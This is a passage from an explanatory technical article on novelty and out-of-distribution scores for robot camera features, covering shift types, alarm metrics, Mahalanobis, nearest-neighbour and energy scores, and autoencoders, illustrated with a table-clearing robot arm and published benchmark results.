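# Out-of-distribution scores on robot camera and depth features

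## What a novelty score on robot camera data is

A learned robot policy is a neural network that maps a robot's observations, mostly camera images, to actions. Engineers usually train such policies on demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the task. The policy works best in scenes that resemble the demonstrations, but robots in real homes and factories keep encountering scenes that do not. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that clothes, pots and pans vary between households and countries, so for a household arm, every new home differs from the laboratory.

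A novelty score is one way to notice such differences while the robot is running. A monitoring program scores each camera image by how much it differs from a stored set of normal observations, called the reference data, and raises an alarm when the score gets too high. Researchers call an image out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the reference data, although Sinha and colleagues note that the field has no agreed, precise definition of the term.

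*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) described an early robot system of this kind. The robot used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to decide when to rely on its navigation network. It drove 50% faster than a cautious baseline in familiar types of environment and went back to the cautious behaviour in novel ones. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) surveyed monitors that relied on past experience, on inconsistencies between outputs, or on uncertainty and confidence. It placed OOD detection in the last group. It classed Richter and Roy's system as "implicit", meaning that its training needed no examples of success and failure.

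### From frame to alarm

One example is a robot arm that clears a table after a meal by moving cups and plates into a tray. An operator has recorded a few dozen demonstrations under one lamp, with one set of crockery and nobody else in view. Then, on different days, someone replaces the lamp with a warmer one, a person walks behind the table, an unknown glass object stands among the plates, and the gripper drops a cup.

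On each of these days the monitor starts from a frame, x_t, the image at time t. A colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels holds about 6.2 million numbers. Comparing two frames number by number is a poor way to judge whether their scenes are alike, because a small nudge to the camera changes many pixels without changing anything important in the scene. An encoder, a network that condenses images, therefore turns the frame into a much shorter list of numbers, the embedding or feature vector z_t = φ(x_t). Some encoders output one vector for the whole image and others output one for each small patch. The encoder can be a general-purpose vision network or part of the policy itself. *A System-Level View* gives the same reason for this step: distances and probability distributions are hard to model on inputs with as many dimensions as an image.

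The monitor then computes the score s_t = S(z_t, R), where R is the set of embeddings of the reference data. S may be, for example, the distance to the average normal embedding, the distance to the nearest stored embeddings, or a reconstruction error. The monitor raises an alarm when s_t exceeds a threshold τ. Developers commonly choose τ using a calibration set of normal runs kept out of R, and many monitors wait for several high scores in a row before acting. The robot's response to an alarm is a separate design decision. In *Challenges in Visual Anomaly Detection for Mobile Robots* (Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues, 2022), a drone flying through a factory stopped its mission and backtracked when the score rose at a thin tape across its path. Its ordinary obstacle detection would have missed the tape.

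*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) describes a system for robot arms that follows these steps closely. The system randomly splits the demonstrations into two equal halves, one for reference data and one for calibration. A standard vision encoder (ResNet18 or DINOv2) produces a vector for every patch of every frame. From the reference half, the system stores the mean and standard deviation of each feature, for each patch and each moment of the task. It matches a new frame to the most similar stored moment, scores the patches, and flags the frame when more than a chosen share of them exceed their limits. A separate vision-language model then classifies the anomaly as harmless or not. The recordings include a dish-clearing task, and the paper's example anomalies resemble those in the example of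 the arm at the table. They include a person walking in the background, classed as benign, and a spilled cup, classed as a failure.

### Changed appearance and changed content

Let x be the frame and a the correct action. A covariate shift changes p(x), the distribution of frames, but not p(a | x), the relation between frame and correct action. The new lamp causes such a shift because it tints every pixel yellow without changing where the cups stand or how to grasp them correctly.

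A semantic shift changes the content of the scene by introducing a new kind of object, event or task. For image classifiers, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats an image as dependent on semantic features s and covariate features c, and its label as dependent on s alone. For the arm, the correct action replaces the label, s covers which objects are present and where they stand, and c covers the light, the tablecloth and the camera's colour balance. The lamp changes the distribution p(c), while the glass object changes p(s) by adding content that never occurred in the demonstrations, which contain no correct action for it.

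Both changes alter p(x). A novelty score measures departure from the reference frames, so a high score alone doesn't distinguish the lamp from the glass. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes concept shift, in which p(x) stays the same but the correct response to x changes. For example, if the household decides that half-full cups should stay on the table, the old behaviour becomes wrong even though the images look the same. No score computed from those images can detect the change.

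The person behind the table is harder to classify. A person is a new kind of object, which suggests semantic shift, but the correct action for clearing cups does not change while the person stays out of reach, so for this task the person belongs with the background. If the arm's job were to hand cups to guests, the person would determine where the cup should go and would belong to s. The image alone is not enough to classify the person, because the task determines which features of the scene affect the correct action.

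Several authors describe this dependence. Hodge and colleagues compare a cleaning robot and a medical delivery robot in the same hospital, which meet different distributions because they do different work. Mantegazza and colleagues note that an oil puddle may be a hazard to a ground robot but not to a drone, and that an open door matters far more to a patrol robot than to a delivery robot. For manipulation, Dura, Balmuş and Ionescu (2026) observe in *RoboVAD*, a benchmark of robot-arm videos, that releasing an object is normal over a container and abnormal on the way there. The dropped cup is therefore a semantic shift, though a single frame may show it poorly. Once the cup has landed upright and the gripper hangs empty above it, the scene can look much like the start of a demonstration.

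Images can also differ from the training data by degrees. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in steps. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. After the first step, the images had clearly changed, but the network still classified four in five correctly. The experimenter has to choose where to draw the line between "in" and "out", and the same is true as a lamp gradually dims in a robot's camera images.

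### Counting alarms

Evaluations treat an alarm as the positive outcome. A false alarm is an alarm on something normal. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) gives a small real example in which an arm reaches for a door handle and a detector applies a threshold to a Euclidean distance. The test used 692 labelled frames, 20% of them anomalous. The detector flagged 82.3% of the anomalous frames, and 73.8% of its alarms were correct. The whole-number counts below reproduce those percentages to the nearest percentage point.

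| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous frames | 114 | 25 | 139 |
| Normal frames | 40 | 513 | 553 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of anomalous frames that raise an alarm, here 114 of 139, or 82%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal frames that raise one, 40 of 553, or about 7%. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of normal frames that raise no alarm, 513 of 553, or 93%. These figures probably overstate the detector's performance, because the same labelled frames were used to choose the threshold.

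Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how common anomalies are in the test data. In RoboVAD, 34,900 of 620,979 frames (5.6%) show an anomaly. A detector with the TPR and false-alarm rate in the table would reach a precision of only about 40% there.

Whether false alarms are counted per frame or per episode matters at least as much. A successful 20-second episode (one execution of the task from start to finish) contains 600 frames at 30 frames a second, so a false-alarm rate of 7% per frame amounts to about 40 flagged frames per episode on average. Those frames may be concentrated in a few episodes or spread over nearly all of them. To know how often the robot will stop unnecessarily, an operator needs the false-alarm rate per episode, which is the share of successful episodes with at least one alarm.

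Raising τ lowers both the false-alarm rate and the TPR. AUROC, the area under the curve of TPR against false-alarm rate, summarises all thresholds at once. It is the share of pairs of one anomalous and one normal frame in which the anomalous frame scores higher, with ties counting half; 50% is chance. The frames in the table form 139 × 553 = 76,867 such pairs. Mantegazza and colleagues report an AUROC of 93% for their factory drone, 86% for a simulated drone in a tunnel and 72% for a wheeled robot in university corridors. But AUROC does not measure how many false alarms a robot will raise at the threshold its operator sets, so Hodge and colleagues recommend that a requirement specify a false-alarm rate at a stated TPR.

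### An unusual frame and a failing policy

All these rates depend on whether "positive" means that the frame is unusual or that the policy will fail. Guérin and colleagues formally separate the two for classifiers. The in-distribution set D_ID contains the inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data. The model's scope D_f contains the inputs on which the model f gives the right answer, D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the true answer. An OOD monitor should reject inputs outside D_ID, and an error monitor should reject inputs outside D_f. D_ID depends only on the data, while D_f changes each time the model is retrained.

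If the arm clears the table under the new lamp, an alarm correctly detects novelty but is a false alarm about failure. A failure that raises no alarm is more dangerous. A policy can fumble a cup in a scene that closely resembles its demonstrations, and a perfect novelty detector would not raise an alarm. The door-handle detector missed a similar failure when the arm's end effector collided with the handle and the score stayed below the threshold.

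Novelty is less closely tied to error for robots than for classifiers. A classifier with a fixed list of labels is bound to be wrong about an object outside the list, so for new classes novelty implies error. But a robot arm that learned to grasp ceramic cups may well lift the glass object too. A single mistake also doesn't determine whether an episode succeeds. Dura and colleagues kept recording after anomalies, and an episode in RoboVAD can contain several and still reach its goal.

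The main reason to use novelty is practical, since failures are rare, varied and expensive to collect, whereas every trained policy comes with normal data. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports that a score learned without any failure examples, combined with a calibrated threshold, detected previously unseen failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) argues that several OOD observations in a row are likely to cause errors in the predicted actions that compound until the policy cannot recover. Its monitor computes novelty in the policy's own embedding space, on the view that unusual embeddings predict failure better than unusual raw images. These are reasons to expect novelty to correlate with failure, but the strength of the correlation has to be measured on each robot and task. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical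 Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) restates the earlier conclusion that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

A monitor that targets failure directly needs different labels. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) labels an episode a failure if it never reaches the last phase of the task. It labels that episode's frames positive only from the onset of the failure, such as the moment the robot drops the object for the last time. It excludes earlier frames from the fit because the policy may still have been behaving as it does in a success. For the table-clearing arm, the lamp and the passer-by would not count as failures if the cups reached the tray, and the dropped cup would count only if the arm never finished the job.

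## Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and energy scores

After an encoder turns a camera frame into a feature vector z, the monitor scores how unusual z is. Three common scores come from work on image classifiers, which are networks that sort photographs into a fixed list of classes. The Mahalanobis score is the distance from z to the average reference vector, in units of the spread of the reference data. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from z to the most similar reference vectors. The energy score instead combines the numbers a classifier uses to compute its class probabilities into a single number.

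Papers on these scores usually count normal images as the positives. Their standard metric, FPR95, is the share of OOD images that pass as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal images. If OOD images are counted as the positives instead, FPR95 is the miss rate (one minus the TPR) at a false-alarm rate of 5% per image.

### The Mahalanobis score

The developer first computes the mean μ of the n reference vectors and their covariance matrix C, a d × d table for vectors of d numbers. The diagonal of C holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record which features rise and fall together. A new frame scores

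d_M(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ) ).

Suppose an encoder for the table-clearing arm produced only two features, with mean (0, 0) and covariance C = diag(4, 0.25). The first feature follows the position of the gripper, which varies a lot during a demonstration (standard deviation 2). The second follows the colour of the light, which hardly varies (standard deviation 0.5). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis scores are √(2²/4) = 1 and √(2²/0.25) = 4. The second score is higher because a shift of 2 is four standard deviations for the light but only one for the gripper, which is ordinary.

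Many papers leave out the square root and report 1 and 16 for these points. This doesn't change the ranking of frames, but a threshold set for one form is wrong for the other. The average squared distance over the reference data equals the number of features, d, so a typical normal frame scores about √d, or about 32 for a vector of 1,056 numbers.

*ReMaD* (2026), a paper on adapting image classifiers to new domains, describes computing the Mahalanobis distance as "whitening" the data, which means rescaling them to have the same spread in every direction, and then taking the Euclidean distance. The score is therefore most sensitive to changes in the directions where the demonstrations varied least. If the operator recorded every demonstration under one lamp, slightly warmer light can produce a very high score even though the arm would clear the table as well as before.

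*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the version of the Mahalanobis score for deep networks that later papers build on. It computes one mean per class and one covariance shared by all classes, then scores an image by its distance to the closest class mean. The paper justifies this by noting that a classifier using softmax, the function that turns its outputs into probabilities, has the same form as a model in which each class's features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a common covariance. This makes it plausible that the features are Gaussian but does not prove it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) later tested such features statistically and rejected the Gaussian assumption.

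Lee and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs of house numbers as the OOD images. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per image, the highest softmax probability detected 32.5% of the house numbers, and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 54.5%. Two additions to the Mahalanobis score raised this to 96.4%, the best figure. The first shifts each image slightly in the direction that lowers its Mahalanobis distance, which requires an extra gradient calculation. The second combines distances from several layers of the network, using weights learned on validation samples. A robot monitor that uses only the plain score is likely to get something closer to the smaller gain.

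Robot demonstrations usually come without class labels, so developers fit one Gaussian either to all frames or to each stage of the task. Rolland and colleagues' patch-by-patch monitor divides the data much more finely and stores no correlations between features, so it corresponds to a diagonal C.

### Estimating a covariance from robot video

The formula uses the inverse of C, which does not exist when C is estimated from too few frames. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), a paper on classifying short texts, points out that the rank of C, the number of independent directions with nonzero variance, is at most the smaller of n − 1 and d. With 500 frames of 1,056 features each, at least 557 directions therefore have an estimated variance of exactly zero.

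Recording more video helps less than collecting the same number of unrelated frames, because at 30 frames a second consecutive frames of a slow arm are nearly identical, and all frames of one demonstration share the same arrangement of cups. A minute of video has 1,800 frames but perhaps a few dozen distinct scenes, while a covariance matrix for 1,056 features has 558,096 separate entries to estimate.

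Variance estimates just above zero do almost as much harm as estimates of zero. If the true variance in some direction is 0.01 and a small sample gives an estimate of 0.0001, a harmless deviation of 0.1 adds 100 to the squared distance instead of 1. New normal frames then score far higher than the frames used in the fit, so a threshold chosen on the fitted frames would cause constant false alarms.

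One remedy is to ignore directions in which the features vary little or not at all. *Igeood* (2022), a paper on OOD detection for classifiers, describes replacing the inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which skips every direction with zero estimated variance. *ReMaD* also drops directions with small variances, because dividing by them magnifies noise. But if every demonstration was recorded under the same lamp, the dropped directions may include the colour of the light, and the monitor would then miss even a large change in that colour.

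Shrinkage keeps all directions and limits how much any of them can count. It mixes C with a matrix that has the same variance everywhere:

C_shrunk = (1 − ρ) C + ρ m I,

where m is the average of the d variances, I is the identity matrix and ρ lies between 0 and 1. In the two-feature example m is 2.125. With ρ = 0.1 the variances 4 and 0.25 become about 3.81 and 0.44, and the scores of (2, 0) and (0, 2) change from 1 and 4 to about 1.02 and 3.02. The light still counts for more than the gripper, but by less.

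The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses ρ from the data so as to minimise the expected squared error of the matrix. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, use it in the form ρ = min(β², δ²)/δ². Here δ² measures how far C lies from m I, and β² estimates the sampling noise in C:

β² = (1/n²) Σᵢ ‖(zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ − C‖².

This formula assumes that the n vectors are independent, but those from robot video are not. Repeating every frame ten times would leave C and δ² unchanged but cut β² to a tenth, so the method would shrink far less even though the data contained nothing new. Near-duplicate frames have much the same effect, so it makes sense to fit only on frames that are well apart in time.

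### A robot scooping rice

Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025) use a covariance of this size in *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*. Their robot arm, with a camera on its wrist, had 45 seconds to scoop rice from one bowl into another. It ran a diffusion policy, which produces actions by refining random noise step by step. A person watched, took control when the robot seemed likely to fail, and then handed control back. The researchers retrained the policy on these short corrections. They compared policies trained on 20, 40 and 60 recordings, with and without corrections, and examined whether the Mahalanobis distance could indicate when to take over.

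The policy's own encoder turned each observation into a vector of 1,056 numbers, made up of two image embeddings of 512 each and two robot-pose embeddings of 16 each. For each policy, the researchers estimated μ and C with the Minimum Covariance Determinant method, which looks for the most compact subset of the reference vectors and uses only that subset, so a few odd frames don't distort the estimate. The method still needs enough frames for the subset to contain more than 1,056 vectors. The paper doesn't give a frame count, but at ten frames a second, its 60 initial demonstrations (869 seconds in total) would yield about 8,700 frames, and the 20-demonstration subset perhaps a third of that.

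Across all recorded trials, the average distance was highest for the policy trained on 20 demonstrations, which also did worst at the task, with 4.0 grams of rice per trial. Moletta and colleagues take this as a sign that the distance captures departure from the training data. The small training set may also have raised the distances through the covariance estimate. Each policy has its own encoder and covariance, and this one had the least data for estimating C, which can by itself raise the scores of new frames.

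Among the better policies, distance is a poor guide to performance. The policy trained on 60 ordinary demonstrations moved 41.0 grams on average and the one trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 corrections moved 49.2 grams, but their distances look similar.

One trial is more encouraging for monitoring. After about 25 seconds, the weakest policy moved the spoon outside the target bowl, got stuck and never recovered. Its distance peaked then at about 160. The two stronger policies started at about 40, close to the 32 expected of normal data with 1,056 features, and stayed far below that peak. But the weakest policy already had the highest distance at the start, before anything had gone wrong. The stronger policies also showed peaks near the end, which the researchers attribute to the robot stopping abruptly and shaking its camera. A monitor with a low threshold would have raised a false alarm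 there.

The distance also stayed nearly constant while the view did not change. A robot stuck in an unusual position therefore keeps a high score, which a fixed threshold can detect but a monitor that responds only to sudden rises would miss. The study provides evidence that the distance can indicate some failures, but it does not show how well an automatic alarm would work, because it sets no threshold and measures no false-alarm rate.

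### Relative and normalised distances

Many features do not help distinguish normal from OOD images, but all of them add to the Mahalanobis distance. Ren, Fort and colleagues examined this in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as normal data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. They split the squared distance into its contributions along the principal directions of C. OOD images lay clearly farther out than normal ones in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, whose combined contribution overwhelmed that of the first 120.

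Their relative Mahalanobis score subtracts a background term:

RMD_c(z) = d_c²(z) − d_0²(z),

where d_c is the distance to class c and d_0 is the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the data without regard to class. The score of an image is the smallest RMD_c over all classes. Directions in which the classes do not differ contribute about equally to both terms and nearly cancel. In the CIFAR experiment, the AUROC rose from 75% to 81%.

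The gain also appeared with CLIP, a network trained to match photographs with captions. Without further training, its features gave an AUROC of 71.4% with the plain score and 81.8% with the relative one. But after the researchers fine-tuned a separate vision transformer on the normal classes, the plain score was slightly ahead, at 94.4% against 93.1%. They suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative features.

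A robot developer has to divide the reference frames into stages, such as reaching, grasping, carrying and releasing, before using the relative score. With a single Gaussian, the "class" model and the background model would be identical, and every frame would score zero. Even with separate stages, the background term cancels any feature direction that looks the same in all of them. The colour of the light is probably such a direction, so the relative score would react less to a new lamp. It could also react less to a new object if the object changes only features that do not vary between stages.

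Another weakness is that novelty scores can depend on the length of the feature vector, ‖z‖. High-dimensional Gaussian vectors should all have nearly the same length, but Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the lengths varied widely in several image networks. In those networks, images with short vectors received low novelty scores whether they were normal or not. Entirely black or single-coloured images often produced short vectors and passed as normal, so a covered or dead camera on a robot could go unnoticed.

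They fix this by dividing every vector by its length before computing μ and C. They tested the change on 44 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with five sets of OOD images. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per image, the average miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the networks improved. In a separate check on three of the networks with 17 kinds of artificial images, the plain score failed on 5, 10 and 14 kinds, and the normalised score failed on none. Of the three networks that did not improve on the OOD sets, two came from a training recipe that already gave vectors of fairly even length, so a developer can check the lengths on normal robot frames before deciding whether to normalise.

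### The nearest-neighbour score

The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the data. The monitor stores the reference vectors, sorts them by their distance to z and reports the distance to the k-th closest, z_(k):

r_k(z) = ‖z − z_(k)‖.

The nearest-neighbour score has an advantage over the Mahalanobis score when normal frames form separate groups. Suppose that reaching for a cup gives feature vectors around (−3, 0) and releasing it over the tray gives vectors around (3, 0). The mean of all frames is (0, 0), so a frame with those features has a Mahalanobis score of 0, which is lower than the score of almost any normal frame, even though no normal frame resembles it. Its nearest-neighbour distance is about 3, which is large if each group is only half a unit wide.

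Fitting one Gaussian per stage also solves this problem. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction, the frame at (0, 0) lies six standard deviations from both stage means. But the developer has to know the stages or find them by clustering, and each stage has fewer frames to estimate its covariance from. The nearest-neighbour score needs no stage labels, and it also handles gradual transitions because the stored data includes frames from the movement between the two stages.

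Sun and colleagues popularised the nearest-neighbour score for classifiers and stressed that it works well only on feature vectors scaled to length 1. On ImageNet, it missed 38% of OOD images at a false-alarm rate of 5% per image, and without the scaling it missed nearly all of them. In their network, normal images had longer vectors than OOD images, and long vectors can lie far apart even when they point in similar directions.

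When vectors are scaled to length 1, Euclidean distance and cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) rank neighbours identically, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v). Without scaling, the two can disagree. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a Euclidean distance of 9 but a cosine distance of 0.

A weakness of the nearest-neighbour score is that it gives every feature the same weight. For example, if 99 features have a standard deviation of 1 and one steady feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, two random normal frames lie about 14.07 apart. If the steady feature shifts by 1, which is ten standard deviations, the typical distance grows only to 14.11, while the frame's squared Mahalanobis distance rises from about 100 to about 200. A nearest-neighbour monitor can therefore miss a change that is small in absolute terms but never happens in normal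 operation, whereas a Mahalanobis monitor with a well-estimated covariance would catch it.

With k = 1, a single bad reference frame, such as one in which the operator's hand strayed into view, is enough to make similar frames look normal. A larger k makes this less likely because k reference frames must be close for a frame to score as normal, but it also penalises rare normal events. If ten demonstrations each contain two frames of some brief movement, the reference data hold only 20 such frames. With k = 50, the fiftieth neighbour has to come from another part of the task, so the monitor would give the movement a high score even though it is normal.

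Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. These values don't transfer directly to video because, at 30 frames a second, 50 neighbours can all come from less than two seconds of a single demonstration. The errors in one odd demonstration could then look well supported. Allowing each demonstration to contribute only one neighbour would prevent this, and k would then be a number of demonstrations rather than frames.

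Published comparisons differ on which of the two distance scores is better. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report an average miss rate of 29% for nearest neighbours and 38% for the Mahalanobis score, although the Mahalanobis score was better on three of the five OOD sets. On ImageNet, the rates were 55% and 87%. Müller and Hein tested 44 other ImageNet networks on a partly different choice of OOD images and found average miss rates of 49% for nearest neighbours, 42.5% for the plain Mahalanobis score and 35% for the normalised one. Which score does better depends heavily on the network that supplies the features, so results from one encoder are weak evidence about another.

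### The energy score

A classifier with K classes produces K numbers called logits, f_1 to f_K, and softmax turns them into probabilities: p_i = exp(f_i) / Σⱼ exp(f_j). Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed to score an image by its energy,

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(f_j(x)),

with higher energy taken as a sign of novelty. (Their general formula also has a temperature setting, here equal to 1.) Logits of (10, 0, 0) give an energy of about −10.0 and a top probability of 99.99%. Logits of (2, 1, 1) give an energy of about −2.55 and a top probability of 58%. The energy is always close to the negative of the largest logit when one class dominates.

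Energy can separate images that softmax scores almost identically. Liu and colleagues compare a normal photograph with a picture of a house number. Their top softmax probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Softmax loses this difference because it depends only on the gaps between logits, not their overall level.

The main theoretical question about the energy score is whether the overall level of the logits means anything. Adding 5 to each logit turns (2, 1, 1) into (7, 6, 6), which leaves the class probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy from −2.55 to −7.55. The usual training loss, the negative log-probability of the correct class y, equals −f_y − E(x), so the added 5 cancels there too. Training on class labels therefore does not constrain shifts that raise or lower all of an image's logits together. A true probability density over images could not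 be shifted arbitrarily at each image, so predicting the right labels does not by itself make a classifier's energy a density.

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of normal images. For example, logits of (0, 0, 0) give an energy of −1.10. If the first class is correct, the training loss pushes the first logit up and the other two down, by amounts that leave the sum of all three unchanged. A step to (2, −1, −1) lowers the energy to −2.09 because the classification has become more confident. The loss does not ensure that unfamiliar images keep a higher energy; that depends on how the network generalises.

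With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of 5% per image, the energy score had an average miss rate of 33%, compared with 51% for the top softmax probability. Average AUROC, which summarizes performance over all thresholds, rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six OOD sets.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the network with a penalty for normal images whose energy is above one limit and outlier images whose energy is below another. The penalty sets the overall energy level, which training on labels alone does not determine, and the miss rate fell to 3.3%. However, the method needs a large collection of outlier images, and a robot developer would have to decide in advance which kinds of unusual scene to include.

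### Logits for a policy without classes

Many robot policies have no logits. The rice-scooping policy, for example, outputs six velocities for the arm. Summing their exponentials would give a number that changed with the arm's direction and did not indicate whether the scene was familiar. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large policies that take images and a written instruction. Some choose each action from a list of discrete tokens, so they do have logits. Their energy would reflect how much higher the model scores some action tokens than others, not whether the objects in view are familiar.

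A monitor can instead take logits from a separate network. An object detector, which draws boxes around objects and names them, outputs logits for each box. For the table-clearing arm, a detector trained on cups and plates might draw a box around the unknown glass and label it "cup" with a high energy. The monitor must then combine the boxes' energies into one value per frame, for example by taking the highest. If the detector draws no box around the glass, the glass does not affect the score.

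CLIP offers another substitute. A developer can write short descriptions of the expected contents, such as "a cup", "a plate" and "a tray", and use the scaled similarities between the image and each text as logits. If the logits are 30, 22 and 20 for an ordinary cup and 24, 22 and 21 for the glass object, the energies are about −30.0 and −24.2. Energy here is close to the negative of the highest logit, so the outcome depends on how well the texts cover normal scenes. An image of the whole table with one familiar cup may match "a cup" well even if the glass object is next to it.

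### Storage and time per frame

Fifty 20-second demonstrations recorded at 30 frames a second give a reference set of 30,000 frames. The table gives the requirements for vectors of 1,056 numbers stored at four bytes each. The last column shows the total time per image that Sun and colleagues measured on ImageNet with a different network, including the time to run that network.

| Score | What the monitor stores | Size | Multiplications per frame | Time per image on ImageNet |
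|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one Gaussian | Mean and inverse covariance | 4.5 MB | 1.1 million | 35.8 ms (with 1,000 class means) |
| Nearest neighbour | All reference vectors | 127 MB | 32 million | 10.3 ms; 7.0 ms with 1% of the vectors |
| Energy | Nothing beyond the classifier | – | Almost none: one exponential per class | 7.0 ms |

At 30 frames a second, a robot has 33 milliseconds to process each frame. Computing the Mahalanobis score would take longer than that at the ImageNet speed, but a robot monitor with one Gaussian or a few stages does far less work than one with 1,000 classes. Nearest-neighbour storage is a problem mainly for image patch features. With 256 patches per frame, the 127 MB in the example would grow to about 32 GB.

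Storing fewer vectors saves memory and speeds up the nearest-neighbour search. When Sun and colleagues stored a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, the miss rate rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. Robot video contains many near-duplicate frames, so thinning should work well there too, as long as enough frames remain from brief stages of the task.

The energy score appears to take the least compute in the table only because a classifier is already running. If a policy has no logits, the robot has to run an extra detector or CLIP on every frame, which can take much more compute than calculating a distance on features the policy already produces.

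### A comparison on driving images

*SAFE*, by Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, compares all three scores on the same object detector. One version detects the object classes of BDD100K, a collection of road scenes filmed from cars, and another detects those of PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. The OOD objects come from two other photograph collections, OpenImages and MS-COCO, with the detector's classes removed. The table shows the AUROC and, after the slash, the TPR at a false-alarm rate of 5% per detected object, both in per cent.

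| Score | Driving, OpenImages | Driving, MS-COCO | Everyday, OpenImages | Everyday, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 77.4 / 21.0 | 75.9 / 19.1 | 81.9 / 26.9 | 83.5 / 29.0 |
| Energy | 79.6 / 45.0 | 77.5 / 39.9 | 83.0 / 41.3 | 83.7 / 43.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 86.9 / 39.8 | 84.9 / 42.3 | 57.4 / 3.7 | 59.3 / 3.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 88.4 / 55.5 | 87.5 / 52.7 | 85.1 / 44.3 | 86.1 / 45.5 |

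On the driving data, the energy score caught 40% to 45% of the unknown objects, about twice as many as the softmax probability. Nearest neighbours caught just over half. A false-alarm rate of 5% per object is lenient for all the methods, because in a street scene with 20 known objects it produces one false alarm per frame on average.

The Mahalanobis score did reasonably well on driving scenes but almost failed on everyday photographs, probably because of the layers it was applied to rather than the distance itself. Lee, Park and Kang observe that such baselines mostly use the last layers of the detector, which serve only to distinguish the known classes and need not preserve what makes an unknown object different. Their method, PLUM, applies a normalised Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage to an earlier layer. On the same four combinations of data, it reached AUROCs between 91.5% and 97.5%.

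PLUM also ranks each box only against normal boxes of similar size, because small and large boxes have different typical distances. In a constructed example where OOD boxes were always two units farther out than normal boxes of the same size, this step alone raised the AUROC from 71% to 92%. A robot monitor could do the same by task stage, comparing a frame of the gripper over the tray only with other frames from that stage.

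The benchmark takes its normal and unknown objects from different image collections, so a score can separate them partly by photographic style. Lee, Park and Kang cite an analysis in which one leading method lost most of its advantage when both kinds of object came from the same collection. Cars and robots see unknown objects through the same camera and in the same kind of place as everything else, so the figures in the table may be too optimistic for them.

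## Reconstruction, distillation and learned-density scores

A developer can replace distances to stored vectors with a neural network trained on the normal frames, and use the network's error on a new frame, or the probability it assigns to that frame, as the novelty score. The network can learn curved and irregular patterns that a mean and covariance cannot describe. But training only controls how the network behaves on normal data, so the scores of abnormal frames depend on how it happens to behave outside that data.

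### Autoencoders

An autoencoder uses one network to compress an input x into a short code, the bottleneck, and a second to rebuild the input from that code as x̂. The developer trains both to minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² on normal data, then uses the same error as the novelty score. Because the code is short, it can hold only what varies between normal inputs, and the second network must fill in the rest from what those inputs have in common.

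*An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) describes an autoencoder that encodes 784-pixel images as 64 numbers. After training on handwritten digits, it failed to rebuild a picture of a shoe, with an error slightly more than three times the next highest error. According to the text, detection would be impossible if the autoencoder had learned to copy any input.

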